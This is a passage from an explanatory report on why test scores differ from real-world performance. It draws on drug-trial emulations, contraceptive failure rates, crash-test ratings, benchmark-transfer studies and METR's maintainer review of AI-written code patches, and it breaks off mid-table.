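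Researchers distinguish efficacy, a treatment's effect under trial conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in ordinary care. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), by Wang and Schneeweiss, documents many reasons the two can differ. Their project, RCT-DUPLICATE, tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance records.

The trial participants differed from the insured patients even though the researchers applied the trials' entry rules to the records. In one trial of a treatment for blood clots, participants were on average 14.7 years younger than the corresponding insured patients. Thirteen trials had a run-in period before the main comparison, often to check that people tolerated the drug or could stop their old one. Two of these trials, on asthma and lung disease, selected people who had already responded well to one of the treatments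 being compared, which favoured that treatment.

Patients in ordinary care also stop taking their drugs sooner, because trial staff work hard to keep people on treatment. Eleven trials raised the dose on a schedule or started with a larger one, and few of the insured patients followed the same schedule.

The comparison also changes for the ten trials that tested a drug against a placebo. Doctors don't normally prescribe placebos, so the researchers instead used patients on another drug that they expected to have no effect on the outcome. Where that other drug was much cheaper, its users may have been poorer, and insurance records contain little information about income.

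### What RCT-DUPLICATE found

For each trial, the researchers searched up to three insurance databases for patients who had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses, and registered their plan before looking at the outcomes. Most results were hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as heart attacks occur in the two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means the event rate was 20% lower with the drug being tested.

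The trial and database results had a correlation of 0.82. In 66% of pairs, the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The pairs varied a lot, as these examples show:

| Trial | Condition | Hazard ratio in trial | Hazard ratio in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.13 |

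The mean difference between the trial and database results was only 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, so the best single adjustment factor would be about 1, or no correction. But the 95% range for individual pairs ran from −0.38 to 0.39. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 in a trial could have a ratio anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 1.2 in the database, which covers both a large benefit and a modest harm.

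Some of that spread comes from error in the database studies rather than real differences in how well the drugs work. Doctors choose who gets which drug, and matching can't remove differences between patients that the records don't contain. The project was designed to test whether insurance records can support reliable conclusions about drugs, and the researchers chose trials that looked feasible to copy. The project's results are therefore an imperfect measure of the gap between efficacy and effectiveness.

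Agreement was much better when the records allowed a close copy of the trial. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 closest copies and 0.53 for the other 16, although the researchers drew up this division after the fact. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, looked for the specific differences responsible. Three of them accounted for nearly all the variation beyond chance in 29 of the pairs:

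- Treatment began in hospital. Insurance records don't show drugs given there, so the database study began after discharge and missed any early benefit.
- The trial made patients stop their usual treatment when it began. This can make them temporarily worse in a way that ordinary patients, who have no such rule, would avoid.
- The drug took a long time to work, and many ordinary patients stopped taking it too soon to benefit.

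The analysis was exploratory, and with only 29 pairs it could easily have found a pattern specific to these trials. Its three explanations also need different responses. The first is a gap in the records, so correcting the trial result for it would be a mistake. The third is a real feature of ordinary care, which a patient deciding whether to start the drug would want to know about.

A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 pairs from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer copies. The average ratio between observational and trial results was again close to 1, at 0.97, but the observational studies gave ratios 24% lower than the trials for blood clots in veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes.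 *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, found a similar pattern, with a median ratio of 0.92 and extreme differences in 43% of comparisons.

A flat deduction for medicines would therefore be wrong for most drugs, and for many it would adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. A separate factor for each type of outcome might work better, but even within one type, individual results vary more than chance would explain.

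### Two printed figures for contraceptives

In medicine, the closest thing to a published correction is found in contraception. The figures given earlier for the pill, 0.3% of users pregnant in the first year with perfect use and 9% with typical use, show how much depends on taking it every day.

These figures also show why a correction has to specify whether it multiplies the failure rate or the success rate. The failure rate is 30 times as high in typical use as in perfect use, while the success rate falls from 99.7% to 91%, a multiplier of about 0.91. Similarly, if an AI model is nearly always right on a test, a small deduction from its accuracy could hide a large increase in its errors.

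The perfect-use figure comes from women's own lives rather than a laboratory, so comparing it with the typical-use figure isolates the effect of user behaviour better than comparing a trial with ordinary care could. Neither figure describes everyone who starts a method, because some women stop using it. According to the Merck Manuals, 67% of women are still using the pill after a year.

Typical-use failure rates for contraceptives are less precise than they look. Merck Manuals gives the same perfect-use and typical-use failure rates for the pill, the weekly patch and the vaginal ring, although users have to remember them at very different intervals. Most likely, someone applied the pill's typical-use figure to the newer methods because separate data were lacking. Typical use also changes over time. Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved*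 (2017) reported new estimates from a 2006–2010 national survey, and these rates varied by women's demographic characteristics.

A woman choosing a method can't easily apply either figure to herself, because people probably overestimate how consistent they will be, and the typical-use figure averages careful and careless users. But when both are printed, she can at least see that the difference between them is large and that her own behaviour can reduce it.

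### How crash tests become stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, rates new cars from one to five stars. In its frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph with a dummy of an average-sized man in the driver's seat and a dummy of a small woman in the front passenger seat. Two more tests cover side impacts, one with a moving barrier and one with a pole.

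The dummies' sensors record forces, accelerations and how far the chest is pushed in. These readings mean little to a buyer, so NHTSA converts them into probabilities of injury. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives the curves. For the head, it uses the head injury criterion (HIC), a number that summarises how violently the head accelerates over a few milliseconds:

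probability of serious head injury = Φ((ln HIC − 7.452) / 0.740)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A HIC of 700 gives a risk of about 11%, and a HIC of 350 gives about 1.6%. The second reading is half the first but the risk is about a seventh, so buyers who compared raw readings would badly misjudge the difference in risk between two cars.

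NHTSA then combines the risks for the head, neck, chest and thigh:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − thigh)

If the four risks were 2%, 5%, 5% and 1%, the combined risk would be 12.4%. The formula treats injuries to different parts of the body as independent. In real crashes, they probably tend to happen to the same people, which would make the true chance of at least one injury somewhat lower.

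To build the chest curve, researchers crashed cadavers on test sleds, worked out how the dummy's chest readings related to the cadavers', and checked the resulting curve against injuries in real frontal crashes. NHTSA rejected an older chest curve partly because it ignored age. The new one includes age, but NHTSA fixes it at 35, roughly the average for drivers. At 30 mm of chest compression, the published formula gives a 4.7% risk of serious injury for a 35-year-old and 22% for a 65-year-old. Because the stars describe a driver of about average age, older buyers can't tell from them how much higher their own risk is.

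For the overall rating, NHTSA weights the frontal, side and rollover results by each crash type's share of real-world injuries, much as the EPA weights its five fuel economy tests by driving conditions. It then compares the total with the average for all vehicles. Ratings range from one star, for a risk much higher than average, to five stars, for a risk much lower than average. Problems the formula can't capture, such as a fuel leak or a door that opens in the crash, get a separate warning symbol, which even a five-star car can have.

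### Why weight limits the comparison

Frontal crash ratings can be compared only between vehicles of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds. The test crashes each vehicle into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting an oncoming vehicle of the same weight, so it doesn't measure the advantage that a heavier vehicle has over a lighter one.

NHTSA says buyers shouldn't compare the star ratings of, for example, a 4,500-pound SUV and a 3,000-pound sedan. If the two collide head-on at 35 mph each and stay locked together, conservation of momentum means the wreck moves at 7 mph in the SUV's direction. The SUV's velocity changes by 28 mph and the sedan's by 42 mph, so the sedan's occupants have a much more violent crash even if both vehicles have five stars.

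The overall rating has the same restriction because it includes the frontal result. Side ratings can be compared across all vehicles because the same barrier hits each one with the same force. NHTSA publishes these limits with the ratings, but a buyer who sees only the stars could easily miss them.

### The rollover curve

The rollover rating depends more directly on field outcomes. It starts with the Static Stability Factor, which is the distance between the left and right wheels divided by twice the height of the centre of gravity. A car with wheels 60 inches apart and a centre of gravity 21 inches high scores 60 / 42 = 1.43. An SUV with wheels 62 inches apart and a centre of gravity 28 inches high scores 62 / 56 = 1.11, so it is more top-heavy. A driving test also checks whether the vehicle tips up in a sharp manoeuvre.

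NHTSA converted this measurement into a risk by fitting a regression curve to police-reported single-vehicle crashes. The curve estimates how likely a vehicle is to roll over in such a crash. The relationship between the laboratory measurement and outcomes on the road therefore comes from crash records, not from an assumption made in advance.

The curve can still become outdated. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, changed how often vehicles got into these crashes. NHTSA estimated in 2008 that it reduced police-reported road-departure crashes by 45% for cars and 72% for light trucks and vans. The agency wanted a new rollover model for vehicles with the system, but decided to wait until it had enough data on their crashes.

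For driver assistance systems that were even newer, NHTSA worked from trials with ordinary drivers. At speeds above 55 mph, drivers crossed solid lane markings 44% less often with a lane departure warning switched on. The agency used this result and national crash counts to estimate that the system could prevent 11% of the relevant crashes. But the system was available only 56% of the time, partly because it needs clear lane markings, so NHTSA reported a range of about 6% (0.56 × 11%) to 11%. This is a small correction with a stated reason, and anyone with better data on lane markings could redo it.

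An estimate for forward collision warnings was more sensitive to the choice of speed data. It was 9% of rear-end crashes (±5 points) when analysts weighted the trial results by the speeds in crash reports, and 15% (±11 points) when they used posted speed limits. The analysts recommended using the speed limits because police had left the speed blank in over 70% of the reports.

### Do the stars predict injuries?

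Star ratings rose far more than injury rates fell. Fewer than 30% of the vehicles NHTSA tested for the 1979 model year would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98% for the 2007 model year. In US crash records, the risk of serious or fatal injury for belted drivers was 1.66% in vehicles from model years 1961 to 1989 and 1.39% in those from 2010 to 2021. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, which is about 0.35 percentage points.

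One likely reason is that the frontal test represents an unusually severe crash. Crashes of that severity make up about 0.3% of belted occupants' crashes and account for less than 9% of their severe injuries. Carmakers can adjust belts and airbags to do well in the 35 mph test without helping much in the slower crashes where most severe injuries occur.

However, this comparison is between eras, and changes in which crashes are recorded could hide some of the improvement. Collisions between two rated cars are a fairer test of the ratings. In the 1990s, NHTSA studied head-on collisions between cars of similar weight and found that drivers of cars with good frontal test results were less likely to die than drivers of those with poor results. The tests seem to have been better at ranking similar cars than at measuring how much safer cars had become.

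By 2007, crash ratings were becoming less useful even for comparing cars, because nearly every car was at the top of the scale. NHTSA responded with new dummies, more injury measures, a pole test, and an overall score that compares each vehicle with the average.

### Three corrections compared

| | Hearing protector derating | Contraceptive failure rates | Rollover rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Percentage deduction by product type | Two printed figures | Curve fitted to field outcomes |
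| Field data | Attenuation on workers' ears | Pregnancies among users | Police-reported crashes |
| Main weakness | Ignores how well each person fits the product | Leaves users to guess which figure applies | Needs years of crashes before it can cover new equipment |

Derating was the easiest method to apply and also the easiest to misuse, because people took a percentage that roughly suited untrained workers as a group and used it as an estimate for each worker. The contraceptive figures for perfect and typical use avoid this problem by showing how much the user matters, but they work only because one kind of behaviour, consistent and correct use, explains most of the gap between them. It would be harder to give a similar pair of figures for a drug whose results depend on the patient's age, other treatments and reason for taking it.

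The rollover curve has the strongest connection to what happens in use, but it also had unusual advantages. Police record crashes whether or not anyone is studying car safety, rollovers are easy to recognise, and a vehicle's width and centre of gravity stay much the same over its lifetime. An AI developer can change a model or the software around it within weeks, so a curve fitted this way would need outcome data that arrive much faster than crash reports.

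## The statistics of when a correction carries over

Regulators worked out the corrections for cars, earplugs and crash tests on one set of products and users, then applied them to others. A correction that is accurate for the systems it was fitted to can still be wrong for a new one. The simplest reason is that two systems with similar scores can have different strengths.

### Case mix

Suppose a laboratory tests two AI systems, A and B, on a set of cases that is 80% easy and 20% hard. In the field, 40% of cases are easy and 60% are hard.

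| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Laboratory score | Field performance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 68% | 0.79 |
| System B | 90% | 75% | 87% | 81% | 0.93 |

The systems score almost the same in the laboratory, but B is 13 points ahead in the field because it is much better at hard cases. No single multiplier corrects both scores. Applying A's ratio of 0.79 to B would give 69% instead of 81%. Applying the average of the two ratios, 0.86, would give 74% for A and 75% for B, which is 6 points too high for A and 6 too low for B.

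Reweighting by the field's mix of cases, as in the earlier example of bug fixes, gets both right:

field performance = sum over case types of (share of field cases × accuracy on that type)

For A, this gives 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68%. The formula needs a separate score for each type, a measured field mix, and some test cases of every type that occurs in the field. It also assumes that accuracy within each type is the same in the laboratory and the field.

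Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, extend this idea from two types of case to a continuous scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. They prove that a change of mix can alter one model's lead over another by at most the distance between the two mixes multiplied by how steeply the lead changes with difficulty. The distance is how far the average case has to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other.

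If easy cases sit at 0 and hard ones at 1, then 40% of the cases in the example have to move from one end of the scale to the other, an average distance of 0.4 across all cases. B's lead rises from −5 points on easy cases to +25 on hard ones, a slope of 30. The lead can therefore change by at most 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, and in the example it changes by the full 12, from 1 to 13. A buyer who knew only the 1-point lead and this limit could conclude only that B's lead in the field was between −11 and 13 points, which isn't enough to choose between the systems.

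Sun and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty, so many benchmarks give some levels of difficulty much more weight than others. But an even spread is only a neutral default, so a particular buyer can't tell from this result how misleading a benchmark is.

### When accuracy within a type changes

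Now suppose hard cases come with vaguer instructions in the field than in the test, and A gets only 35% of the field's hard cases right instead of 50%. Its field performance is 59%, but reweighting still gives 68%. Splitting the hard cases into clear and vague ones would reduce this error, but only if the test contains some vague ones. Measuring the field mix more precisely wouldn't help.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) examines the same problem in consumer surveys that use language models in place of people. It finds that reweighting stays biased when people with the same recorded characteristics respond differently in the two populations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a doubly robust method for evaluations that combine human and automated ratings. The method uses both weights and predictions of the outcome, and it stays accurate if either one is right.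 This protects against bad weights, but not against a change in the field that neither the weights nor the predictions reflect.

### Which differences can be adjusted for

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can validly apply a result from one setting to another, a property they call transportability. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution, using the same formula as for A and B.

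The second example replaces age with language skill. Language skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which nobody recorded. Language skills differ between the two cities. If that is because New Yorkers learn languages younger, and ages are the same in both cities, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the result may need reweighting. Both explanations can fit the recorded data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which one is right.

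A company buying AI could easily face this problem if its software issues have longer descriptions than those in a benchmark. Reweighting the benchmark by length may help if the descriptions are longer because the work is harder, but it would introduce an error if they are longer because the company's template adds standard text that doesn't affect the model's performance. Someone has to know how the company writes its issues to decide whether to reweight.

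In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, the treatment changes a biological marker, so the weights have to come from people in the target population who took the treatment, not from the population as a whole. Chatbot conversation length is similar, because a weaker model may need more turns to finish the same job. If so, reweighting every model by the same mix of conversation lengths would be a mistake.

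Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases systematically by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. They then use algebraic rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the result in the new setting and, if so, which formula to use. If every variable is marked, the original study doesn't help calculate that result.

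Researchers have to supply the assumptions that the method makes explicit. For drug trials, they know enough to suspect specific causes, such as treatment that began in hospital before the insurance records started. They know much less about which features of a task determine whether a language model succeeds, so any diagram would be more speculative. When the diagrams don't lead to a single answer, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses them to look for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the settings they allow.

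Even two well-supported results may not combine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of one study in which systems with higher benchmark scores write legal drafts with fewer defects, and another in which lawyers remove a certain share of defects in review. Suppose a weaker model's drafts contain 80 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones, and lawyers catch all the obvious ones, or 80% of the total. A better model's drafts contain 50 fewer obvious defects and just as many subtle ones. Multiplying the two results predicts that 20% of the remaining 50 defects, or 10, will survive review. But the lawyers catch the 30 obvious ones and miss the same 20 subtle ones, so the client sees no improvement.

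### Identical evidence, different decisions

Reweighting requires separate scores for easy and hard cases, but developers often publish a single overall score. Suppose a third system, C, gets 86% of both easy and hard cases right. It has the same laboratory score as A, but in the field C gets 86% of cases right and A gets 68%. A buyer who needs at least 75% should deploy C and reject A.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* proves that no calculation on the shared score can lead to both decisions, because any such calculation would give A and C the same result. An error margin or a calibration figure has the same limitation if it comes only from the evidence that the two systems share.

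This result depends on what counts as evidence. If the developer also publishes separate scores for easy and hard cases, A and C no longer have the same evidence, and the formula can distinguish them. Both systems must also be realistic possibilities. If a buyer had good reason to believe that every available system does much worse on hard cases, the buyer could rule out C, and the single score would be more informative. The proof also assumes that each system has one correct decision for a given use, and it requires the rule to be right for every system.

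That last requirement is so strict that evidence can fail it almost everywhere and still support a rule that is nearly always right. One experiment used Tox21, a collection of laboratory results on the toxicity of chemicals, with seven test results as the evidence and an eighth as the basis for the decision. When chemicals with identical evidence were grouped together, the eighth result varied within 97.9% of the groups. But a rule that gave every chemical the most common eighth result in its group was wrong for only 1.19% of chemicals held back for checking.

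The low error rate is less impressive than it sounds because one answer was far more common than the other. In the full Tox21 data, the best rule based on the seven tests made only 15% fewer errors than always giving the more common answer. A similar rule for materials in the JARVIS database used the predicted energy needed to form a material to make a decision that depended on an electrical property, and it was wrong 20.3% of the time.

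The researchers then tried deciding only the clear cases and measuring the rest. Errors on the materials fell to 0.128%, but only 2.46% of cases were clear. This approach was cheaper than guessing if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. For the chemicals, where guessing was already quite accurate, the threshold was about 1%.

Adding one well-chosen measurement can also help. In another test on materials, it let the rule settle 72% of cases with 0.54% wrong. But that measurement had a correlation of 0.98 with the property behind the decision, so using it was close to measuring the answer directly, as a buyer of AI would by auditing a sample of field cases. None of these experiments involved language models, so the percentages don't apply to AI products, although the proof does.

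A larger test with the same mix wouldn't help with A and C either, since it would only measure the 86% more precisely. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same problem in counts of disease. A thousand reported cases could mean that doctors detected half of 2,000 infections or a tenth of 10,000. Testing a random sample of people can distinguish the two, but counting the reports more carefully can't.

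### Straight lines between old and new tests

A correction only has to work for the systems that people actually build. If those systems follow a regular pattern, a fitted equation may be good enough. The best-known examples of such patterns come from image recognition models that are now several generations old.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the same labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. The scores closely followed a straight line:

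new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 60% would get about 46%. The line works for both models, but a single multiplier would not, because the ratios of new score to old are 0.86 and 0.77. The ranking of models hardly changed. The same team also remade CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images, and found a steeper line with a slope of 1.69, so the two tests needed different equations even though the exercises were similar.

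Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, when they should have lost the most if developers had tuned them to the old images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the new set was matched to the old one. Recht's team had matched the images by the share of workers who agreed with each label, and noise in those shares made some of the new images look easier than they were. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Despite the matching error, the line still described the two test sets accurately.

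Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for similar lines across more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted the scores on a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. A line on this scale has the form:

Φ⁻¹(new score) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old score)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution in the crash-test formula. With illustrative values of a = −0.5 and b = 1, a strong model's score falls from 98% to about 94%, while a weaker model's score falls much further, from 84% to about 69%.

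The table gives R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line explains, for some of their comparisons.

| New data | R² |
|---|---|
| Remade ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| Remade CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models with earlier training on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models without it | 0.536 |

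On the wildlife photographs, models with and without earlier training on ImageNet followed different lines, so an equation fitted to one group would have been wrong for the other. A test on breast tissue had no reliable line. Models that scored about 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. Adding random noise to ordinary images also weakened the pattern.

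Models that score higher on familiar data can even do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrongly labelled data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Anyone publishing an adjustment factor would therefore need scores from the new setting before trusting a linear relationship between old and new scores, because good results on the old test don't show whether one exists.

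### Language models and agents

Language models are less uniform than the image models in these studies. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, and products add software around them. Recent comparisons have still found some stable relationships, mainly in how models rank.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on mathematics problems and on new versions of them that changed details such as the numbers and names but kept the solution method.

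| Benchmark | Original score | New version | Change (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME (competition) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 0.81 |

A multiplier based on AIME 2024 would be about 0.83, but GSM8K and Beyond-AIME need almost no correction. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger drops to models' familiarity with widely circulated problems. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable overall, although GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024.

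Rewording questions has a similar effect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed models' scores but largely preserved how the models ranked.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the surrounding software is a further source of variation. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used agents' results on part of a benchmark to predict their scores on the whole of it, across eight benchmarks. The best predictions had an R² of 0.90 when the new agent resembled earlier ones, but only 0.65 when it used software that was absent from the data behind the predictions. Even in the hardest comparison, the predictions still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the partial and full benchmarks share many tasks, so this is much easier than predicting performance in use.

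Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection for software developers, but most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two by sending identical questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The chatbots scored 3.4 points lower on average, but the gap varied a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower as a chatbot on a test of whether models flatter users, while on some other tests chatbots scored higher than the API.

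Rankings held up much less well here, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two routes, probably because many of the systems had nearly equal scores. The correlation was 0.11 on a general knowledge test where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Small differences between the routes can easily reverse the order of systems with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

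The cause of these gaps is hard to identify. Adding the chatbots' suspected hidden instructions to the API requests only reduced the average size of the gap from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The companies also don't disclose exactly which model version each chatbot uses, so some of the gap may come from different models. If outside researchers can't reproduce the chatbot through the API, they can't work out a correction from API tests alone.

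Predictions get harder still when the job changes. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten partly trained models' scores on simple coding tests with how well the finished models later worked as coding agents. Only some of the tests were useful predictors, and nothing about the tests showed in advance which ones would be. Each finished model had gone through a different company's training, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

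Tests may disagree partly because some models are better prepared for a given test than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became much more consistent after every model had adapted to the task. This is encouraging for a company that will train a model on its own work, but less relevant to one that will use the model without further training.

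### An average factor and the next model

Suppose a publisher has measured the gap between test and field for many models and wants to apply the average to a new one. The average can be precise even if individual models differ widely. With n models whose gaps have a standard deviation of s, the approximate 95% margins are:

margin for the average = 2 × s / √n

margin for one new model = 2 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

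The first margin shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second never falls below 2 × s. The range the second margin gives for a new model is called a prediction interval.

The AIME 2024 results show how much wider the interval for a new model is than the interval for the average. Cheng and colleagues report an average drop of 14.2 points across 16 models, with a 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0. That implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, so the prediction interval for another model of the same kind is roughly 3 to 26 points. One of the 16, MiniMax M2, dropped 29 points. Testing 100 models with the same spread would estimate the average to within about 1 point, but the prediction for a new model would still have a margin of more than 10 points. Neither interval accounts for the choice of problems, and a different set of 30 might have given a different average.

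In the drug trials, too, the average difference was close to zero, but the differences for individual drugs were large. If a publisher reported only the margin of error for the average, its correction factor would look far more reliable than it is for any one product.

A fitted line can also estimate the average well but predict a single model's score poorly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line relating 34 leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The line predicts about 82% on the science test for a model that scores 70% on the coding test. Near the middle of the data, the line's position is uncertain by only about 3 points, but the prediction interval for a single model is ±16.2 points, or roughly 66% to 98%.

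A separate correction for each developer may not carry over to that developer's new models. Google's models were on average 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's 6.9 below it, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released after the researchers had fitted the line, was 2.9 points above it. A correction based on Anthropic's earlier models would have put Opus 4.7 almost 10 points too low.

Prediction intervals also assume that the new model resembles those already studied, but buyers are usually most interested in stronger models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this assumption with methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When fitted to weaker models and applied to the strongest 30%, most of the methods did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. A doubly robust method did best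 on the stronger models, but it was significantly less accurate than the others when new models resembled old ones.

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action would be justified throughout the range the evidence supports. By the estimate above, a model that scores 84% on the original AIME 2024 problems would probably score between 58% and 81% on new versions. Someone who needs at least 50% could accept the model, while someone who needs at least 70% would have to test it on new problems first.

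## Studies that mark the same AI output by a stricter standard

To fit an adjustment factor for AI, researchers need a laboratory score and a measure of field performance for the same systems, but few such pairs exist. They can more easily take work that an automated grader has already marked and ask experts to mark it again by the standard they apply in their jobs. The model, task and output stay the same, so any difference between the two marks comes from the standard of success.

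The closest thing to a measured AI adjustment factor comes from the study of SWE-bench Verified that METR published in March 2026.

### The maintainer review

METR recruited four people who maintain projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces software documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

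The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, and 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being fit to merge. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed the original human-written versions of 47 fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones seem to have needed little work, because the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Maintainers' judgements are partly subjective, and a project's standards can change after it merges a fix.

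### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers reject a third of human changes that their own projects once merged, some of their rejections of AI code probably reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR adjusts for this in three steps:

1. Find the share of issues on which the AI's change passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it. A change that failed the tests counts as rejected.
2. Divide that share by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human changes. A model with 34% would get 34 / 0.68 = 50%.
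3. Subtract the result from the model's test score. The test score needs no adjustment because every human change passes the tests.

The average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The averages in this table follow from those two gaps:

| | Average for the five models | Gap from test score | Ratio to test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | | |
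| Passed and accepted by a maintainer | 22.7% | 34.9 points | 0.39 |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | 33.4% | 24.2 points | 0.58 |

METR's headline rejection rate of roughly half already includes this adjustment. A ratio of 0.39 suits a project that wants to know how many AI changes its maintainers will accept at first review, since its own reviewers may be just as strict. The ratio for comparing AI code with human code that projects have merged is 0.58.

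The standard error understates the uncertainty in the second ratio, because METR treats the 68% acceptance rate as exact. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. That range alone would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, and the ratio between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept 10% of bad changes and 68% of good ones. They accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, so the share of those changes that were good would be (39 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 50%, rather than 58%.

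The first step assumes that no maintainer would want a change that fails the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of those issues. Correcting for that case barely changes METR's results, although the 31 changes were not a random sample. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it covered only problems that its model kept failing.

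Even with perfect data, five models would be too few to choose between a multiplier and a fixed deduction. Both give the same prediction for an average model, but for a model that passes 90% of the tests, a multiplier of 0.58 predicts that maintainers would accept 52%, while a deduction of 24 points predicts 66%.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that a substantial share fell into the last group, so style doesn't explain the whole gap.

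These reasons for rejection call for different corrections. A company writing a quick internal tool may not care about a project's conventions, so rejections for style shouldn't count against the model in that case. Rejections of changes that don't work should still count, because those changes are useless to everyone. When METR counted as successes all changes that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from changes that were nearly ready.

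### Differences between projects and models

The adjusted gap was more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn.

| Project | Average gap (points) | Standard error |
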